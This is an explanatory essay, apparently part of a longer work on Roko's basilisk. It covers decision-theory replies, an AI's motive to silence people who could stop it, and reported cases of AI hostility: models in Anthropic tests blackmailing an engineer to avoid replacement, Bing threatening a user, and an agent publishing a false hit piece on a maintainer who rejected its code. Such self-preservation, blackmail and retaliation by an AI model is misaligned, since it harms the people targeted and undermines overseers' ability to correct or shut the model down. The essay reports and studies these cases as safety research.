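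Kollin and colleagues go further and propose that people set aside, or "bracket", anyone their choice affects in ways they are clueless about, and decide by its effects on everyone else. In the charity example, this means saving the child. The proposal is about helping others, but it allows different episodes in one person's life to be treated separately, so it can be extended to a threat against oneself. The person would set aside the future self whom one AI or another might torture and consider the present self, who would lose 100 units by giving in, so she should refuse.

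Bracketing can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Someone who follows these rankings might make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Kollin and colleagues offer a version for sequences of choices that avoids this problem. Bracketing also doesn't protect a person who is confident that one threat is more likely than the other, because she isn't clueless about them.

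### Rules for very small probabilities

Other remedies change how people treat small probabilities or large harms, so that they need not compare opposing threats. One is a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad anything can be. If the limit is a billion units, a difference in probability of one in a billion is worth at most one unit, and no mugger can raise that value by naming a larger number. But harms near the limit count as almost equally bad, so someone with such a function might see almost no difference between a billion years of torture and a trillion. It is also hard to justify any particular limit, except on the grounds that it gives the desired answer.

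Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that there may be a principled reason for this, because very small probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, but it concedes that the threshold remains somewhat arbitrary. The rule can be dangerous. A person who ignores every risk of one in ten million, and takes ten million such risks, has about a 63 per cent chance of suffering at least one of the accidents. She could also ignore a risk of one in 100,000 by dividing it into a thousand different ways the same accident could happen, each with a probability below her threshold.

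The economist Robin Hanson proposed a third remedy in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He argued that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. If a stranger says that *N* lives depend on your five dollars, you should therefore give this a probability of no more than roughly 1/*N*, which keeps the expected number of deaths at about one or less, however large *N* is. Yudkowsky later objected that anyone who followed this rule strictly would have to reject good scientific evidence that her actions could affect enormous numbers of people. The rule also applies poorly to the basilisk. It counts against the claim that one donor's money will save everyone who would have died before the AI arrived, but the threat is only to the donor.

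The second and third remedies might also weaken the case for doing alignment research. One researcher has only a small chance of preventing a catastrophe that would affect a huge number of people, and a rule strict enough to exclude the basilisk might exclude that chance too.

Some philosophers think looking for such rules is a mistake. They defend what critics call fanaticism, the view that any good outcome, even a certain one, is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently better one. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he keeps making similar offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks well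 worth making. After 50,000 of them, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she will almost certainly die that night.

Someone who thinks she went wrong could say that she should have refused one of the exchanges, but then she would have given up a tenfold gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or they could say that each ticket was better than the one before but the last was not better than the first, which means denying that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept making all the exchanges, refusing one of them, or giving up transitivity, and all three are unattractive. A bounded utility function, for example, leads her to refuse an exchange.

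Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) adds that people who reject fanaticism can have odd preferences. They may prefer a sure thing to a long shot while knowing that they would prefer the long shot after learning how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, whatever they learned. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024), Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies that the general principles behind this argument, and behind a related one from Beckstead and Thomas, are inconsistent with fanaticism.

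This debate is unresolved, so we can't dismiss the basilisk just by saying that its probability is tiny. But a fanatic has no special reason to obey it either. She has to consider every small chance of a vast outcome, and some of those outcomes are far larger than the torture of one person. If she cares about other people, a one in a billion chance that her money will help save trillions of future lives outweighs a one in a billion chance that an AI will torture her. If she cares only about herself, she still has to work out which of the opposing threats is more likely. And if her utility is unbounded, her calculation may have no answer. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that, for a certain class of unbounded utility functions, an agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously can't assign a definite expected utility to any action.

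### What alignment work does to the researcher's own risk

Alignment work is meant to make a misaligned AI less likely to exist. If it does, it protects the researcher along with everyone else, a benefit she overlooks if she considers only whether her work might anger such an AI.

Let *P* be the probability that a hostile AI comes to exist if she does some other job, and *δ* the amount by which her alignment work lowers that probability. Let *L* be the harm such an AI would do to her in any case, for example by killing everybody, and *h* the additional harm if it singles her out for punishment. Finally, let *r*₁ be the probability that a hostile AI would single her out if she had worked on alignment, and *r*₀ the probability that it would do so if she hadn't. Her expected harm is:

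- With alignment work: (*P* − *δ*)(*L* + *r*₁*h*)
- Without it: *P*(*L* + *r*₀*h*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in her personal risk:

*P*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)*h* − *δ*(*L* + *r*₁*h*).

If this is positive, alignment work makes her less safe. The left term is the extra danger of being a target, and the right term is the protection she gets from making a hostile AI less likely. The expression leaves out Roko's AI because that AI would be benevolent towards most people. Including it would favour alignment work, since it would punish people who don't do it.

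She can estimate some of these quantities much better than others. *L* is roughly the loss of the rest of her life. Experts disagree widely about *P*, but they have evidence, including how present AI systems behave and how well attempts to control them work. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the paper by Kollin and colleagues, draws a similar distinction. The commenter agrees that bracketing counts against acting on ideas like acausal trade, but doubts that people can bracket the danger from AI itself, because many people who worry about the long term think AI is fairly likely to kill people soon.

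*δ* is harder to estimate. Some critics think that certain kinds of safety research make AI more useful and so speed up its development, in which case *δ* could be negative for that work. But people can at least study what a line of research has achieved and who has used it. Nobody has comparable evidence about how acausal punishment affects *r*₁ − *r*₀, and even the sign of that effect is unknown. An AI might also harm researchers for ordinary reasons, such as to get rid of people who stand in its way, and evidence could help people estimate that part of the difference.

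Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is one in ten and that 5,000 alignment researchers together lower the probability of a hostile AI by five percentage points. An average researcher's share, *δ*, is then one in 100,000. If *L* is 1, the protection she gets from her own work is worth about 0.00001. The danger of being a target outweighs that protection only if (*r*₁ − *r*₀)*h* is more than about 0.0001. If the additional harm is as bad as death, this threshold is an extra one in 10,000 chance of being singled out, given that a hostile AI exists. If the harm is a thousand times worse than death, the threshold is one in ten million.

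She can make the required chance as small as she likes by imagining a worse punishment. But this counts against alignment work only if she has some reason to think that *r*₁ is greater than *r*₀, and she has no such reason in the case of acausal punishment. She may have one if she considers only ordinary motives, but then the harms are no longer unlimited.

Either way, her choice changes little. If she quit, a colleague might take over her work, which would make *δ* even smaller. Even if nobody did, her leaving would add only one in 100,000 to the one in ten chance of a hostile AI that she already faces.

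## Ordinary routes to retaliation: obstruction, spite and learned behaviour

A hostile AI could harm someone who had worked on alignment without relying on any theory of predictions or policies. It might want her out of its way, or training might have given it a tendency to punish. It might imitate the vengeful machines in its training text, or its owner might tell it to go after her. Researchers can look for all of these tendencies in existing systems.

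### People who can still stop it

Imagine that a company runs a misaligned AI that wants to make paperclips, and that one of its engineers has noticed something odd in the logs. If she finishes her investigation, the company will retrain the AI, which will then make no paperclips. It doesn't have to resent her to want to prevent that. Let *V* be the value it places on carrying on, and *q* the amount by which acting against her would lower the chance that someone stops it. Let *k* be the expected cost of acting, including the risk that the attempt gives it away. It has a motive to act if

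*qV* > *k*.

While the AI is weak, *k* is probably large. If *V* is 1,000 and silencing the engineer lowers the chance that someone stops the AI by one percentage point, the AI gains 10. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the attempt leads the company to delete it, it loses about 50, so it does better to behave well and wait. Yudkowsky made this point in a list of theses that the economist Bryan Caplan answered in 2016. Yudkowsky expected a paperclip maximizer to show no sign of its real aims until it was almost certain to win. Once an AI has won, nobody can stop it, so *q* is zero and it no longer has this motive to silence the engineer. The engineer is therefore in most danger between these two stages, when the AI is strong enough to risk a fight but people could still win.

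Some alignment researchers are in the engineer's position, especially those who test or monitor a particular system and can have it withdrawn. So are system administrators, security staff, executives and government officials who have never thought about alignment. A researcher who only publishes papers is much less exposed, because attacking her would not remove the papers. Someone who has left the field is even less exposed, since she is no longer in the way. Changing jobs could therefore make a person safer from this kind of retaliation, although her replacement would take over the risk.

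Models have already acted on this motive in tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company with access to the company's email. The emails showed that the company planned to replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Other companies' models behaved similarly when Anthropic gave them the same kind of test. Fortune (2025) put the blackmail rate at 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, the models had the chance to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

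*Teaching Claude Why*, a later Anthropic publication by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), includes some of the text that models wrote before deciding to blackmail. One model had instructions to serve American interests, and an employee named Kyle was about to decommission it. The model reasoned that it could not serve those interests once it was gone, and that "the most effective approach" was to use what it knew about Kyle's affair. It expressed no anger at him, and chose him because he was in charge of the decommissioning and had a secret.

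The rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the testers supplied a motive, a secret and a deadline, which most people's inboxes don't contain together. The results suggest that an AI might act against people well before it has good odds of success. A written threat to an employee is easy to report, and a patient AI of the kind Yudkowsky described would not have sent one. Anthropic has changed its training since then, and Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of zero on these tests for Claude Opus 4.5, though they add that this applies only to the situations they tested.

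### Harm that has no target

Most people who expect a misaligned AI to be dangerous do not expect it to target anyone in particular. Soares sets out the usual argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI that is completely indifferent to people will still seek energy and materials, and living things contain a good deal of energy. If it surrounds the sun with collectors, the Earth freezes. Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real rival. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everybody than to watch them all forever.

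That last reason is also about obstruction, but it applies to the whole species. An AI with this motive might start by killing the people most able to build a rival, including alignment researchers, chip designers and the staff of every other AI company. It would soon kill everyone else too, so a person who gave up alignment research to avoid offending it would still die.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed much of this in a comment under the essay. He guessed that killing everyone would gain a powerful AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by a month. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income (a trillionth being about $100 a year, by his figure) on many things it cares about only slightly, including the wishes of gods most people don't believe in. So he thought that even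 a very weak preference about human beings could decide what happened to them. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, mostly because AIs might be fighting one another or might still be weak enough to need threats. Soares answered that the essay was only about an AI with no such preference, and that making an AI care even a little about people is nearly as hard as the whole alignment problem.

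If Christiano is right that weak preferences matter, then a weak preference for hurting people matters as well as a weak preference for helping them. He mentions that AIs "may just not like humans very much". Since hurting someone might take a superintelligence almost no effort, an AI that placed even a tiny positive value on a person's suffering would have a reason to cause it, even without any threat or expectation of something in return. This argument depends on whether anything would give an AI such a value.

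### How training could produce spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, define a spiteful agent in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This includes agents that like harm in general, hate a particular group, or are vengeful, meaning they want to hurt those who seem to have done wrong. It excludes agents that punish only to deter others. The paper is mainly about conflicts between AIs, but its account of how spite might arise applies equally well to an AI that turns on people.

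Developers could select for spite by accident if they kept whichever agent did best against the others. Suppose two agents each have 5 points, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. If it does, it leads 4 to 2, so a developer who keeps the higher scorer will keep the agent that did the damage. A developer who instead compares each agent's score with what it could have earned will prefer an agent that left its opponent alone and still has 5. After many rounds of selecting the higher scorer, an agent might come to value its opponent's loss for its own sake, because that loss has always gone with success.

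Training that involves bargaining may also favour spite, because others will expect an agent that visibly enjoys retaliating to carry out its threats, and will give way more often. This could commit an AI to punishing people without anyone intending it. However, the AI would have learned to retaliate against whoever it bargained with in training, and nothing in that process connects its desire to retaliate with what donors or researchers expected of it years before.

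Macé and colleagues also consider that an AI may learn to retaliate by imitating people, who often do so even when it does them no good. They cite a 2019 review by Jackson and others, which found that people taking revenge do not seem to be thinking about deterrence, and sometimes take it in ways that could not deter anyone. Many religions have gone further and condemned sinners to eternal torment. Vengefulness may once have been useful, but it has spread to cases where it is not, and the same could happen in an AI.

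Their most interesting example concerns punishments that never take place. In a repeated game, a player may follow a "grim trigger" strategy, cooperating until the other player's first betrayal and then punishing for ever. If all the agents in training settle on this strategy, none of them betrays the others, so none ever has to punish. Training then can't correct a punishment that is far too harsh. The agents would look peaceful until, outside training, they met somebody whose behaviour they took for a betrayal.

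An alignment researcher might well be that person. She may have lied to the AI in tests, changed its goals or recommended that the company delete it, and an AI with a strong sense of injury could resent her for any of this. But it could equally resent the engineers who trained it, the users who insulted it, or the executives who sold its labour. An AI motivated by group hatred might hate alignment researchers, Americans or human beings in general. Of these motives, only vengefulness might lead the AI to single her out for her past work, and even then it would first have to see that work as a wrong.

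The suggested remedies take fairly little effort. Developers can judge agents by their own results rather than by whether they beat others, replace zero-sum games, and remove needless retaliation from the examples that models imitate. They can also search for situations that provoke spite and penalize the spiteful behaviour. But a useful agent must sometimes punish, since one that never does is easy to exploit, and an observer may find it hard to tell a measured response from a spiteful one. Macé and colleagues think these measures are moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

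They are less sure that the measures would work when most needed, which is when alignment has failed. The AI would then have goals its makers did not choose, and the makers may not have kept control of this one feature either. They might have kept it if habits learned early in training become the AI's final goals, but they would need to predict which habits will survive. If training leads to much the same goals whatever the early habits, only the overall objective can make a difference. Macé and colleagues could not say which picture is correct. They also offer no evidence that any existing model is spiteful, so for now their account is a list of things that could go wrong in training, with plausible reasons for each.

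### What models learn from text about hostile AIs

Language models learn from human writing, including a century of stories about machines that turn on their makers and a lot of worried writing by alignment researchers. A model that has learned how AIs behave in these texts might behave the same way in a similar situation. If so, people who write about vengeful AIs could help produce one. Several groups tested the general idea in 2026.

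For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most writing about AI filtered out. For the remaining two, they added millions of invented articles, stories and papers about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other. The researchers then gave every version 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests at people's expense. About two thirds of the scenarios resembled situations in the added documents. The rest tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered.

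| What the model learned from | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none in situations they didn't cover, while the documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect. All four models then had the same further training to turn them into assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one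 trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about a fault early may make it easier to train away.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Most of the safety examples used to train Claude 4 were conversations, and hardly any showed the model acting on its own with access to tools. The model seems to have treated Kyle's emails as the start of a drama and continued it as an AI in fiction would. In a related test, it behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied only to the Claude character. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories didn't mention blackmail.

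When the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined a temptation much like those in the tests, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers got the same result with a far smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, rather than facing one itself.

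OpenAI found smaller effects in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. Researchers trained a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice's documents, either those about good AIs or those about bad ones. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. The documents still made the expected difference on multiple-choice questions like Tice's, but the difference disappeared on most tests of conversation. On tests where the model carried out tasks, average scores were about the same whichever documents it had read. In conversation, even the model that had read about bad AIs did at least as well as one that had read neither set. The researchers thought the documents might have made the model more alert to misbehaviour of any sort.

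In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave a model 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who assign ships according to a charter of fair rules instead of choosing the cheapest crew. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed so that the right answer was the cheap crew instead of the fair one. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It retained its knowledge of the rules, and its answers to direct questions still favoured them over profit.

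It would follow that a few examples of behaviour can easily overwrite a motive a model has picked up from reading. This is reassuring if the model has read too many stories of vengeful machines, but less so if its good conduct depends on reading about kind ones. The finding about what the model said is also worrying, because if a model can praise the charter while ignoring it, a developer can't rule out a vengeful motive by asking the model.

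None of these experiments measured revenge. Tice's scenarios were about deception, flattery, avoiding shutdown and gaining power, and the blackmail tests were about preventing something that hadn't happened yet. The experimenters didn't train a model on stories in which an AI hunts down alignment researchers and then test how it treated people in that job. The fairest reading is that such stories might make a model behave slightly worse if developers did nothing about it, and that developers can do a good deal to prevent this.

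### Chatbots and agents that turned on particular people

A few models outside the laboratory have been hostile to specific people. In February 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained the confidential instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it looked him up, found what he had done, and replied that its rules were more important than not harming him, though it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. In another conversation it threatened to publish his personal details and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree.

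In the same month, the journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in The New York Times in which Bing's chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot, and many people wrote about the episode. In 2024, Roose reported that unrelated chatbots from other companies now seemed to dislike him. Meta's Llama 3 ended a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose." He suspected that the newer models had learned from the coverage to treat him as an enemy of AI.

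Roose's case is the closest example so far of an AI holding a person's past against him. If his explanation is right, a model can acquire hostility towards someone from what other people write about him, even if he never did anything to it. The same could happen to a well-known alignment researcher if enough people described her as a jailer of AIs. But the evidence is a few conversations rather than a controlled test, and a chatbot's answer can vary a lot with the wording of the question. Neither chatbot could act against its target except by writing to whoever was using it.

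The first well-documented case of an AI taking action came three years later. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster, in response to a task labelled as a good first one for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human contributor who understands the code, and because he had set the task aside for people who wanted to learn.

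The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the article presented invented details as fact and speculated that he was afraid an AI would replace him. In a second article, the agent drew the lesson that one should "fight back". It later apologized but left the first article up. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its article and not to his account.

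Some days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator had told it to find and fix faults in scientific software and to blog about its work, and had otherwise mostly left it alone. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to let humans or AIs intimidate it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the article without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

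If the likeliest account is correct, an AI harmed a real person for getting in its way, with little effort and no elaborate reasoning. It may have been trying to change his mind, as the models in Anthropic's tests were, or it may just have produced the kind of complaint that people post online when a project turns them down. Shambaugh thinks the difference hardly matters to the victim, but it does matter for predicting who the next victim will be. The agent attacked the man who had rejected its work that week, not the people who had trained the models it ran on or anyone who had written about controlling AI.

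The news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up, and later withdrew the article. By then, two separate AI systems had put false claims about him on the public record, where future models may learn from them. He wondered whether an AI screening his next job application would find the agent's article and conclude that he was a bigot. That AI would have no grudge against him, and the employer might never know why it had marked him down.

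### Owners who want their critics punished

The operator may have ordered the attack, and the danger of people using agents to harm others doesn't depend on the AI's motives. Shambaugh observes that one malicious person used to be able to ruin a few lives at a time. With a hundred agents to collect information and publish accusations, the same person could reach thousands, and the victims would have little chance of finding out who was responsible.

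Caplan thought this the most plausible way for a dangerous AI to come about. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not automatically nice, but this alone did not alarm him, since people are not automatically nice either. He expected many governments to build nasty AIs on purpose, which frightened him no more than nasty governments already do. That comparison may understate the danger. A government that wants to persecute its critics now has to rely on many officials, police officers and informers, some of whom will stall or refuse, and it would lose that check if obedient machines could do the work.

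David Althaus, who studies the risks posed by malevolent people, is more pessimistic. He points out that sadists enjoy other people's suffering, and that fanatics may believe it is right to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", which might mean everyone who rejects their ideology. Future technology could let them do this on a larger scale than any earlier regime could. Unlike Roko's AI, such people have a reason to punish past conduct that doesn't depend on an argument about incentives.

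Alignment researchers have some particular reason for concern here. Several have publicly criticized powerful companies and called for limits on what they build, and someone who made a fortune or a political career out of AI might want revenge. Journalists, regulators, trade unionists and opposition politicians are in the same position, usually with more enemies. A ruler of this kind would also gain something from punishing past critics, because current critics would notice and might be deterred. Quiet technical work on alignment would attract much less attention than public criticism.

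If alignment means doing what the owner intends, better alignment would make the problem worse, because an AI that destroys a critic's reputation on its owner's orders is aligned in that sense. The agent in Shambaugh's case may also have been following instructions. Shambaugh remarks that ChatGPT or Claude would have refused to write such an article if asked through their websites. Protection against this sort of retaliation comes from models that refuse certain orders and from laws and institutions that prevent any one person from controlling the strongest systems, and giving up alignment research would provide neither.

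### Fair treatment and deals

If an AI could have a grievance, developers might avoid retaliation by giving it no cause for one. Some developers have begun to take the idea seriously. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the document allows for the possibility that the model has "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Anyone who accepts that possibility has a moral reason to treat AIs decently, whatever the AIs might do in return.

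There is also a practical argument for satisfying some of an AI's preferences. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* notes that training may give AIs preferences that nobody intended, some of them very easy to satisfy. Refusing to satisfy these needlessly turns an AI that might have cooperated into an opponent. Redwood Research, which works on controlling AIs that may be misaligned, therefore suggests that developers consider granting such wishes, provided that this doesn't make the AI much less useful or give it larger ambitions. An AI would lose the benefit if its developers caught it behaving dangerously. This condition is important because giving in to threats would teach AIs to make them.

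Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying misaligned AIs to cooperate. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would usually refuse. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of receiving 10 units if it cooperates, and a one in a billion chance of seizing 10²⁰ units if it rebels. Cooperating has an expected value of 9 units, and rebelling has an expected value of 100 billion. Forethought would therefore like developers to give AIs constant absolute risk aversion, which means that an AI's attitude to a gamble of a given size does not change as it gets richer.

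One such AI might value *x* units at 1 − e⁻ˣ. Ten units are then worth 0.99995 and 10²⁰ units are worth practically 1, so the larger prize is hardly better than the smaller. The AI therefore cares about how likely it is to get either. If it has a 90 per cent chance of being paid for cooperating, it will cooperate when a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and rebel when that chance is 99 per cent. As Forethought acknowledges, the method should work on moderately powerful AIs and will fail on any that are almost certain to succeed if they rebel. The AI must also believe that people will pay, and people have little history of keeping promises to machines.

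The method therefore covers roughly the period when obstruction is most dangerous, in which an AI is strong enough to consider fighting but could still lose. An AI in that position might accept a modest reward and leave the engineer alone. A deal offers much less protection against the other motives. An indifferent AI has no grievance to remove, and once it is strong enough, it doesn't need the reward. An AI that learned in training to enjoy its rivals' losses would enjoy them no matter how well people had treated it.

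Decent treatment is most likely to work on a vengeful AI, since it would leave less to avenge. But it would only help if the AI and its makers had similar ideas of what counts as an injury. MJ Rathbun called it discrimination when a volunteer applied an ordinary rule about who may contribute code. An alignment researcher who wants to find out how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching has to deceive it, and one who finds a serious fault has to change the model or have it shut down. She can do this considerately, and perhaps explain it to the model afterwards, but she can't avoid it altogether. Training may do more than considerate treatment. Kutasov and colleagues gave their models stories, including many about an AI that stays calm in difficult conversations and sets reasonable boundaries. Mixing these in reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and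 3.

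## What belief in the threat has done to people

People have suffered from expecting a superintelligence to punish people for working on alignment or for neglecting it. The first reported case slightly predates Roko's post, which describes it. Roko expected readers to doubt that anyone would take such a punishment seriously enough to act on it, so he offered as evidence that one person at the Singularity Institute had worried about it to the point of having "terrible nightmares". The nightmares presumably came from discussions at the institute.

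### An angry reply and a ban

Yudkowsky's reply, which LessWrong reproduces, called Roko an idiot and continued partly in capital letters. He wrote that people must not think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only this could give such an AI a motive to carry out its threats. He thought it was obvious, though not formally proved, that people should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He was banning the post so that it would not give people nightmares or give distant superintelligences such a motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about these AIs knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself.

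Anyone who missed that last remark could easily conclude that Yudkowsky thought Roko was right. Yudkowsky then deleted the post and with it the comments, including the objections to Roko's argument. He also banned the subject for about five years.

A few months later, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki about an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it, and assured readers that "they really do believe that". LessWrong users who thought the argument was wrong couldn't discuss it on their own site. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and David Auerbach wrote in Slate, under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the argument's premises. LessWrong objects that neither Slate nor anyone else who repeated this claim cited evidence beyond the moderators' own behaviour. The musician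 Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 video, and in 2018 Elon Musk contacted her after thinking of the same pun.

Yudkowsky later gave his reasons on Reddit. He called his reply foolish and said that Roko had taken him by surprise. He was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured for thinking it had promptly published it. He thought it obvious that an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated values would never do such a thing. But he feared that some variant of the idea, among a large class of similar ones, might survive the objections. He thought nobody could benefit from reading any of them, so he saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely the danger was.

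He wrote this after years of ridicule, and it makes him look better than his original reply did. Most of it is consistent with what he wrote in 2010, when he already worried about nightmares and doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But in the 2010 reply he also said that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", so readers had some reason to think he sounded frightened of the idea itself.

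### Silence or open rebuttal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Instructions for making a dangerous weapon are one example. Bostrom also includes cases in which knowing something makes a person a target, as Roko thought knowing his argument did. If the argument is false, the post is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but people who believe the argument can still lose sleep over it.

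Yudkowsky argued that when an idea has no benefit, even a very small risk is enough reason to suppress it. That would be correct if suppressing it did no harm, but the ban did considerable harm. It suggested to outsiders that LessWrong took the argument seriously, prevented the people best able to answer the argument from doing so, and made the post more attractive. LessWrong compares the result to internet horror stories and links to shocking images, which people pass on partly because others warn against them.

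The reputation of AI safety suffered as well. Peter Hurford has argued that people who promote too many strange ideas at once will find it harder to get people to listen to any of them. The basilisk combines superintelligence, unusual decision theory and simulated torture, and LessWrong suggests that such ideas may put off conventional computer scientists.

Open rebuttal also has a disadvantage, because refuting the argument means repeating it to people who may not have heard it. Bostrom's paper offers another option: in many cases, "the best response is no response". Here that would have meant leaving the post up with the objections underneath, and it might then have been forgotten like most forum posts. We can't know this, and LessWrong itself warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

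The best course also depends on how many people already know the idea. Before he published, Roko could have shown his argument privately to a few people who understood the decision theory, and nobody would have lost anything. By 2014 a national magazine had described it, so silence could protect very few people, and it left frightened readers with the most sensational accounts. LessWrong has allowed open discussion since the ban ended. When someone argued there in April 2026 that the basilisk might work on humans after all, readers voted the post down to minus eight points.

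### How many people it has frightened

There is no reliable count of the people affected by Roko's basilisk. Gwern, a well-known LessWrong user, wrote that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously", and was amused that outsiders kept explaining who was affected to people who didn't fit the explanation. Roko does seem to have been affected, since he later wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas".

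In 2023 the moderator Raemon reported in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user arrived who was worried about the basilisk or something like it. This is consistent with Gwern's description of the site's existing users, most of whom had probably seen the objections. Some of the newcomers may have joined because they were afraid.

One a month is about a dozen people a year. This figure is a rough impression, not a survey result, and it leaves out anyone who worries in private or asks for help elsewhere. The true number could be many times higher and still be a tiny fraction of the people who have heard of the basilisk. The figure also doesn't measure how badly these people suffer or for how long.

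One of them commented under the moderators' post that they had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months, had recently tried to face the fear by reading about it, and felt stuck. The commenter mainly worried about having already thought about it in too much detail. Yudkowsky had also made thinking in enough detail the central condition for the threat in his 2010 reply. That condition should be reassuring, since nobody has that much detail, but someone who doesn't know how much is too much can only check by thinking about it again.

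### Anxiety loops and what might help

Raemon had repeatedly seen a newcomer explain the fear, other users explain why it was unfounded, and the newcomer ask about a special case they had not covered. No explanation was enough, because there was always a chance that the newcomer had misunderstood it and was still in danger. Raemon concluded that many of these people were in an anxiety loop, in which looking for reassurance kept the anxiety going.

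Raemon therefore asks distressed readers to consider why they are thinking about the subject, as well as whether the threat is real. They may be responding sensibly to an important question, or they may just find it interesting. But something frightening and confusing may also have started a spiral that no longer has much to do with the question. Or they may already have been anxious for some other reason, and the basilisk became the thing they worried about. He thinks the last two explanations are more likely for anyone in distress, though he admits that this is difficult to judge in oneself.

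He also argues that people should stop thinking about acausal extortion. If the danger is real, thinking about it makes matters worse, and if it isn't, worrying about it wastes time. The advice is sound, but the first half of the argument could easily frighten an anxious reader, since it treats the thoughts themselves as a possible source of danger.

The rest of his advice is practical:

- Get enough sleep, food, exercise and company, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is difficult.
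- Find something else interesting to think about.
- See a therapist, or try a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and behaviour. A commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade.
- Ask a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person. Friends may agree more readily if they know that the conversations will end.
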